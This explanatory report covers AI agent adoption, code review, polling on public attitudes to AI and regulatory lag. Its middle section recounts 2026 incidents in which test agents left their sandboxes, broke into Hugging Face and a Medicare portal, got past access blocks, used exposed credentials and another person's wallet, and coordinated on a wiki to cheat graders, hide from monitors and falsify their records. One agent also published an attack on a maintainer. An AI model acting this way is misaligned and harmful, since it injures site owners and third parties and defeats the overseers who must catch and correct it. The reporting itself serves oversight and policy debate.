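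Each code reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and automated review soon covered more of them than people did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment, which looks like the rubber-stamping that Feng and colleagues feared. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not fall, but these measures include only faults that somebody has found.

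Broader data suggest that people are reviewing code less, with some qualifications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI involvement, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with it. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it came from a few very active people. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per line of code also declined, even on changes with no sign of AI.

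He and his colleagues regard their company as an upper bound for the industry, because it paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged experiments. Gains there were large in newer projects but almost absent in old code, and most firms have a lot of old code and limited budgets for AI tools.

### Why output trails activity

A merged pull request is only one step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured each stage from lines of code to finished releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, as a multiple of what it would have been without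 them.

| Measure | Activity after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Each stage of production combines work from the previous stage with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one is useless without more of the other.

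Suppose that the two inputs count equally at some stage. With that elasticity, its output is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the work arriving from the previous stage, such as finished code, and H is human effort, such as reviewing. Both start at 1, so Y is also 1. If agents double the code and reviewers do no more than before, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. If reviewing capacity doubles along with the code, output doubles too. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a company can have far more code but few more products.

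The bottleneck is only one possible explanation. Large projects take time to finish, so some releases may still be coming. Developers may also be writing code that isn't worth releasing, now that writing it takes so little effort. Demirer and colleagues can't measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, where many of the gains may be.

Demand can also be a limit. The researchers counted new applications in four large marketplaces and found that the number had risen broadly since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces, and a growing share of these apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people haven't found them yet.

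### Evidence for a fast shift or a slow one

The gap between code and releases is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that faster execution leaves the rest of the job in place. Their expectation that organisations will take decades to adapt is less well supported, because the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to automated tools within months. However, few firms are so willing to experiment, and this one may have made the change more to cope with the volume of code than as a deliberate redesign.

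National adoption rates matter little to the strongest version of the case for a rapid shift, because the feedback loop in AI research needs only a few laboratories to use agents heavily, and they do. The bottleneck in the GitHub data could slow that loop, since laboratories also depend on people to review code and on scarce computing power to test ideas.

The Claude Code data suggest a trend that forecasts of capability leave out: if people grant agents more freedom as they gain experience, autonomy in use can keep rising for some time after models stop improving, because new users will become regular ones. It is uncertain how far this trend will spread beyond programming. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but as Anthropic points out, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could make people in those fields slower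 to trust it.

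## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about oversight

People can safely give agents more freedom only if somebody notices when an agent exceeds its authority. Incidents in 2026 are better evidence than usage data of whether that happens. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged cases of their models getting into real computer systems without permission during research or testing. OpenAI has given precise enough dates for several of its cases to show how long it took to discover and disclose them.

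### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, searched for material that might help them pass, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

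OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before that. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal system, responders discovered that agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. They took the system offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again.

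The monitoring had partly worked. Software raised alerts and people looked into them. But OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents, so each team dealt with its own part of the problem and the tests continued.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems set off an alert on 19 July. Without that separate attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify its agents as the source of the breach.

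### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI then reviewed its records and found many more cases. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The table lists the main incidents from training and testing, based on accounts from the companies and the news. A dash means these accounts give no date.

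| Incident | Happened | Operator learned | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, into June | — | — | Early September |
| OpenAI: hospital-bed statistics | 17 June | 13 August | — | 15 October |
| OpenAI: research organisation's dashboard | June | 13 August | — | 15 October |
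| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | 25 September | — | 15 October |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July (Hugging Face announced it on 16 July) |

OpenAI took 57 days to discover the hospital case, about 55 to discover the Medicare case and 91 to discover the wallet case. An agent can finish a task in minutes, so each discovery came too late to stop the agent.

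Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a single year of hospital-bed figures on a government website. When the site blocked it, the agent got around the controls and took 24 years of data. Another agent needed a few public figures from an international research organisation. It used login details it found exposed on a web page, downloaded 1,489 records with users' names and email addresses, and changed a setting on a live service. A model that needed test currency to finish a programming job did less harm. It used somebody else's wallet to pay the fees, but the currency had no market value.

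In the hospital and wallet cases, a person who checked only the agent's final answer would have seen a set of statistics or a working program, with no explanation of how the agent had produced it. In their written reasoning, however, both agents had questioned whether their actions were ethical before going ahead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, adds that the automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that training can teach models to cheat in this way, because a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and makes the model more likely to cheat next time.

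The number of runs made the problem much harder. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A person who spent one minute on each run and never slept would need about 1,900 years to read one billion of them. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, but OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation runs only after the incidents. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training favours whatever earned a high score.) The records of the June cases had existed for weeks before any monitor flagged them.

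### The 84 days before Australia heard

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

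OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened. The company was unaware of the breach for about 55 of those days and knew about it for at least 29. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI did not need better monitoring to report a breach it already knew about. It emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. Government procedures therefore added to the delay, though far less than OpenAI did.

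Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)) and promised immediate notification in future.

By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The difference partly reflects how OpenAI classified the two events, a distinction that matters little to a website's owner. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident but regarded the activity on a German wiki as another instance of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

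OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German wiki about programming, where they swapped advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that when moderators began deleting the pages, one agent pointed the others to a backup. Independent researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, which suggests that someone there knew. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks, and its statement didn't include the date it found out.

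OpenAI has since created a standard process for such reports, which it launched on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Cases that affect outsiders go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication can make sense, because a public report about an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the flaw's owner, who can repair it.

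### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

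METR mainly added an explanation of the agents' behaviour. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to defeat. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to gather information for the group.

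The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but monitoring software and later investigators depend on those records.

METR could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in time. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions. There was so much material that METR had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". METR also concedes that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring companies from inviting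 investigators. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that an adequate inquiry would need dozens of properly independent people.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to models and training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents at several developers. Such lists are a poor guide to which company has the worst agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may simply have published more. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases.

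### Faulty tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

The other three developers traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had breached three organisations during such tests. The earliest breach happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The model exploited a flaw in a third party's service and changed the company's internal systems. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that was running a security test, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a closed environment. Google's case had a similar origin.

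Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents didn't have to get past a barrier to reach the internet. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that agents resist control, but they show oversight working no better, because the developers wrongly believed a barrier existed.

### Incidents in ordinary use

Amazon's cloud business had a similar problem outside a test. In December 2025, one of its cost-tracking services failed for 13 hours in part of China after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this user error. It said that Kiro requests authorisation by default but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool could have caused the same outage. Even if Amazon is right, the agent had more power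 than intended in a system that customers relied on.

An OpenClaw agent was also running without close supervision in February 2026 when it proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, the agent published a blog post attacking his character and motives. The agent's anonymous operator later said they hadn't ordered the post or read it before it was published. Shambaugh had no security team or contract to turn to, and at first he didn't know whose agent it was.

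Website owners face that problem on a larger scale. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited test areas of its sites and tried to misuse its tools. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms* reports that the agents' heavy downloads also contributed to a partial outage in May.

### Failed supervision or unusual conditions

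OpenAI has a reasonable argument that the behavior of its test agents is weak evidence of how its products behave. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents lacked the instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that surround a commercial product. In a later experiment with the same hacking test, ChatGPT's standard scaffold and instructions cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. Both results are OpenAI's own, and a hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attacking agents, although such a small group would have had less help from other agents.

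The argument is less convincing for the June cases. Those agents also lacked product safeguards, but several of them were looking up public statistics, which customers ask agents to do every day. They went too far because they kept trying after a refusal. OpenAI wrote in a July post that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, but a newer internal model often kept looking for a way past it. The same persistence helps an agent finish a long task, so developers can't simply train it away.

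The known incidents are extremely rare compared with the billions of agent runs. That is reassuring for one person using one agent, but much less so for society as a whole, because a tiny share of so many runs can still be a lot of cases. The same is true of the irreversible actions in Anthropic's usage data.

Misconfigured tests and missing safeguards explain how the agents were able to act, but not why responders let a test continue on 27 June or why Australia waited another month after OpenAI knew. Operators have a poor record of noticing and reporting incidents in time, even though these companies had complete logs, security staff and access to their models' reasoning. Most businesses that use agents have none of these, but they also run far fewer agents and look at more of the results, so their record could be better or worse.

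### Pauses and new safeguards

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model behind the attack on 25 July. It also paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted those runs on 28 August.

The next pause came within a month. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and several ways out, which the company says it closed. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's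 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI now blocks live internet access during training and evaluation. This should prevent most repeats of the June incidents, but it can't protect the public from commercial agents, which need the internet to do their work.

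OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision counts in favour of OpenAI's oversight, because this time the company acted before release. The case also weakens the argument that only prototypes misbehave. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but that did not by itself reschedule the release, and the model's future is unclear.

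Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is less clear when each resumed, but the restrictions didn't stop the company from releasing Opus 5.5 in September.

Detection may have become faster. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October dated from May or June, but the latest happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. In that incident, an AI grader that was supposed to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

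On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In its own tests, OpenAI also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. OpenAI relied partly on such reasoning to reconstruct the incidents of May and June, so similar behaviour in newer models may be harder to find.

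## What the public knows about agents and what it wants

The claim that the public is falling behind AI agents can be about awareness, understanding or preference. Awareness is whether a person has heard of agents. Understanding is whether she knows what they can do and that she may be the one supervising them. Preference is whether she wants them and how much freedom she would give them. More information could close a gap in awareness or understanding, but it may not change preference, because someone who knows what an agent does can still refuse to use one.

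### Awareness of AI and of agents

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults, of whom 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. The share who had heard a lot rose seven points between 2024 and 2025 but only one point in the following year, although Pew had also changed the wording slightly. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots grew faster, from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

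In a new question, Pew also asked people what technology they think of first when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). The published list includes every category that reached 3%, and agents are not on it.

This suggests that many people picture AI as something that talks. They may expect bad advice from an AI system but be less prepared for one that spends their money or deletes their files. But the first thing that comes to mind is a poor measure of everything a person knows. Pew also counted brand names as chatbots, and ChatGPT has included an agent since 2025, so someone who books her travel with that agent could easily end up in the chatbot category. About seven in ten people gave some other answer or none.

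Awareness is just as widespread in Britain. The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were aware of AI. Among people aged 16 to 19, 84% said they knew a lot or a fair amount about it, compared with 9% of those aged 85 or over. Like Pew's, these figures don't show how many people have heard of agents.

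People can also use AI without recognising it. iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don’t Realize They’re Using It* (January 2025) reported a Gallup estimate that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI in the past week and that about two thirds hadn't realised it. Agents may be even harder to notice, because the same chat window can answer questions and take actions, and some agents don't disclose to outsiders that they are AI.

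### Surveys that ask about agents

Few surveys ask about agents, and the results are hard to trust. DSIT asked about similar systems without using the word "agent". Its question described workplace AI systems that can "perform tasks, make decisions and take action on their own", for example by setting goals or starting new workflows, and 19% of British adults said they had used one in the past three months.

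That is probably too high. DSIT's other figures imply that about 32% of adults used generative AI for work, so roughly three in five of them would have to have been using agents. Little other evidence from that winter suggests such wide use. Many respondents may have been thinking of an office assistant that drafts emails, or any software that does something automatically.

An American survey that did name agents has the same problem. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of 1,505 adults that Elon University carried out in May. One fifth of those who used language models, and 36% of users aged 18 to 29, said they had already built their own custom AI agent. If the users are the 65% of adults who had used a language model in the past week, one fifth of them is about 13% of all adults. In Pew's survey, only 18% of adults were extremely or very confident that they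 could use a chatbot, so it would be surprising if 13% had built a true agent. A chatbot with saved instructions is easier to make, and some companies have sold such chatbots under similar names.

Other surveys avoid defining "agent" by asking about services or tasks. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly survey that began in October, asks about "AI services", which it defines for respondents as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This wording is clear, but it groups people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe with people who let it order the ingredients.

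In July, Epoch AI (2026) asked 1,106 employed Americans whether AI now did all or nearly all of any of ten tasks that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%. The question measures delegation directly and doesn't depend on whether people know the word "agent". But it doesn't distinguish agents from chatbots, since a worker might delegate data analysis to a chatbot by pasting in a spreadsheet.

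### What people expect AI to do

Surveys of public understanding of AI often test vocabulary. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for, and 34% correctly chose "large language model". Even among daily AI users, only 41% did. The question is a weak test of understanding, because people can supervise an agent well without knowing the abbreviation, or know it and still approve every action without reading.

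Beliefs about what AI can do are more useful, but harder to judge as right or wrong. In a June poll by YouGov (2026), 56% of American workers thought that AI definitely or probably could not do other people's jobs as well as those people do, and 29% thought it definitely or probably could. The majority may well be right, since even coding agents have not replaced programmers.

In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the experts are roughly right, the public's median forecast is about seven years too late.

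The experts' forecast may also be too late. Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of about four hours in March 2026. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would reach eight hours by October 2026. For tasks like METR's, the experts' median forecast could therefore be more than three years late, and the public's more than ten.

The public looks much less mistaken about ordinary work. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks imply an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes in October 2026. Reaching eight hours would take 4.8 more doublings, or until the middle of 2028 if each took four months. But the horizon had grown from just 13 minutes since March, and at that growth rate it would reach eight hours around 2034. Both calculations extrapolate far from little data. Still, they show that people may forecast a late date because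 they don't know about recent progress or because they have a stricter standard for what counts as doing the job, and we can't tell which from the median date alone.

Most people also think that AI affects their lives or soon will. In the Elon poll, 18% of Americans said that it already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026) found that three quarters of people in Germany expected AI to change society noticeably within five years. Bitkom represents the digital industry, but its finding conflicts with the idea that the public is unaware of AI's effects. Those respondents also expected faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict decades of adaptation.

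Surveys provide even less evidence on whether people know they have to supervise agents. Two thirds of the language-model users in the Elon poll said they checked answers against other sources, and 51% had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly. These are good habits, if the self-reports are accurate. But checking an answer before using it is easier than supervising an agent, because the agent may already have acted by the time its user reads the result.

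### How much freedom people would give an agent

The clearest survey question about agents came from YouGov, which asked Americans in April how much they would be comfortable letting an AI agent spend without their final approval. Fifty-six percent would not let an agent shop for them at all, 24% wanted to approve every transaction, and only 10% would allow purchases above $25 without approval. Ipsos similarly found that most Americans want the final say over transactions and would limit shopping agents to small purchases or brands they had approved in advance.

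British opinion is at least as cautious. In a December 2025 survey by YouGov, 42% distrusted AI to provide information or recommendations, and 60% distrusted it to make decisions or take actions. 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without approval for each action. That 72% would rule out agents that make the user an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale, and perhaps also those that make the user an approver, if the agent asked only about its most important steps.

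The same survey suggests that the objection weakens when the task is specific. Only 42% said they would never trust AI to make travel decisions, compared with 64% for financial decisions and 62% for driving without human oversight. A traveller might therefore reject autonomous AI in general and still let an agent choose her hotel. These two positions are not directly comparable, because she could still approve the booking herself.

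What people do may also differ from what they tell a pollster. Experienced users of Claude Code turned off approval requests more often than new users did, and shoppers may likewise become less cautious with practice. In YouGov's polling, only 34% of people who used AI to find recipes refused to let an agent shop for them, which hints at the same pattern. But these people probably trusted AI more to begin with, and an unwanted purchase can be harder to undo than faulty code.

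### What Americans want from AI development

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or more carefully, and did so before agents were widely available. In July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow development down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which covered a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Fox News asked voters a similar question in December 2025, and Pew Research Center did so in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In October, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the latest results from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago.

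| Poll | Answers offered | Too fast, or wants more caution | Too slow, or wants more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Slow development down, or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
| February 2026 | Too quickly, too slowly, about right, not sure | 63% | 2% |
| October 2026 (published) | Too fast, too slow, about right | 64% | 8% |

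The rows probably differ more because the questions differed than because people changed their minds. In the last two polls, people could say they were content with the present pace, but the December 2025 question made them choose between care and speed. The table therefore can't show that support for a slowdown has grown. Worry about AI has risen a little, with 63% of voters in the Fox poll extremely or very worried, seven points more than two years earlier. In June, The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% were worried about AI's increased use.

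About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to make protecting the workforce a priority. Both aims are easy to support because the question doesn't mention any trade-offs. Answers are less consistent when polls include a competing aim. In September, after the reports on the Hugging Face attack, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents favoured slowing AI development, though very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A government could hardly slow down and still develop AI faster than China unless China slowed down too.

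### Opinion in Britain, Germany and elsewhere

British and American views of AI's overall effect are very similar. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, while 13% thought the reverse. Pew found that 40% of Americans expected AI's effect on society over 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. King's College London (2026) reported in spring 2026 that 48% of people in Britain would rather avoid AI-based technologies, although 43% agreed they would use AI in future and 26% disagreed.

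Support for legislation is stronger still in Britain. In DSIT's survey, 80% agreed that the government needed to pass laws to make AI systems safer, including 59% who agreed strongly, and 71% wanted laws to stop AI from replacing jobs. But the risks respondents named most often suggest they were thinking more of chatbots and fake images than of agents. These risks were inaccurate information (74%), privacy and security (69%) and the spread of false information (64%).

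German opinion looks either much more favourable or about as wary, depending on the question. Bitkom found in April that 69% of Germans saw AI mainly as an opportunity. A month later, Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026) reported that 42% would rather live in a world without AI, as would 32% of AI users. These findings are compatible, since someone can see commercial opportunities in AI and still prefer a world without it.

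Countries differ more in how much people trust the government to regulate AI than in how many people want regulation. In a KPMG study of 17 countries that Axios described in 2023, 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. The share who were confident in their government's ability to regulate it was 86% in China and 70% in India, but only 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. People in China may be less free to criticise their government to a pollster, so the gap could be smaller than it appears. The study also predates almost every agent product.

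### Is the public behind?

People who think the public is behind can point to the late median forecast, the confusion over what an agent is and the risks people think of first. Others could argue that the public is ill-informed about the details but more concerned than its governments, and that its concern about control has turned out to be reasonable.

The second reading fits the dates better. Most American voters wanted a slowdown in July 2023, when Auto-GPT was less than four months old and dependable agents were still a year away. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly urged a slower pace only in September 2026. In the 2023 poll, 86% of voters also thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Nothing of that size has happened, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal escaped their operators' control, and most people had been asking governments to prevent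 that kind of failure.

The public was concerned early, but its concern is better evidence of what people value, above all having a human decide before anything irreversible happens, than of what agents are likely to do. A preference people held before agents existed can't be a judgment about agents, and someone who distrusts every new technology would also have been concerned early, without being well informed.

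Ignorance doesn't explain public concern about AI very well, because the people who know most about it don't seem to worry least. Young Americans use AI more than older Americans, and in YouGov's test 60% of Generation Z knew what an LLM was, compared with 18% of Baby Boomers. Yet 48% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. CBS News found no close link between age and opinion, so the difference may depend on the question, but neither poll found young people less worried. In Germany, however, Bitkom found that 58% of people who didn't use AI wished for a world without it, compared with 32% of users. Using AI may make people like it, or people who dislike it may avoid using it.

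On balance, the second reading is better. Teaching people more about agents could help them supervise agents better and bring their forecasts closer to the experts'. But there is little reason to expect it to make them want faster development or fewer approvals, so a company that assumes customers refuse because they lack information will probably misjudge them.

Public opinion is much less clear on who should act. Fox News found voters almost evenly split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%) as the best overseer of AI. Two thirds of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% felt the same about companies' ability to develop it responsibly. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats were sceptical of government regulation. By 2026, with a Republican in the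 White House, those figures were 61% and 74%. Much of this distrust seems to depend on which party is in power, so it could shift again at the next election even if the rules and the technology stay the same.

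## Why law may lag and what should be done about it

Most people in the United States and Britain want their governments to control AI, but governments may not be able to act in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to pass a law. He concedes that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments shouldn't use their grave powers hastily, but some of the delay is unintended.

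### Why laws come late

Legislators usually want evidence of harm before they restrict a product, and the evidence tends to appear only after people have started using it. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, control gets harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it.

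Anthropic's lobbying followed the early part of this pattern. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't say exactly how, so a detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft. His account isn't neutral, because waiting for evidence also suited the companies that stricter rules would have bound.

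It is less certain that agents will become hard to change. Large firms are building them into their work and would resist a ban, but a developer can change a default permission for every user with a single update. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. For agents, that would mean acting early on whatever will be hardest to undo and regulating settings and interfaces later.

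Statutes also become outdated because legislators must define what they regulate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, published a definition of agentic AI in October 2026 that differed from its previous ones, according to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). A regulator can revise its guidance fairly quickly, but a legislature has to pass a new statute to change a definition in an old one.

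Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argue that technology has accelerated in recent decades while legal and ethical oversight has slowed, a mismatch they call the pacing problem. If so, slower progress in AI would close only part of the gap. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), finds that some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. Courts can sometimes reinterpret outdated rules, but new rules have to be written for problems that have no oversight.

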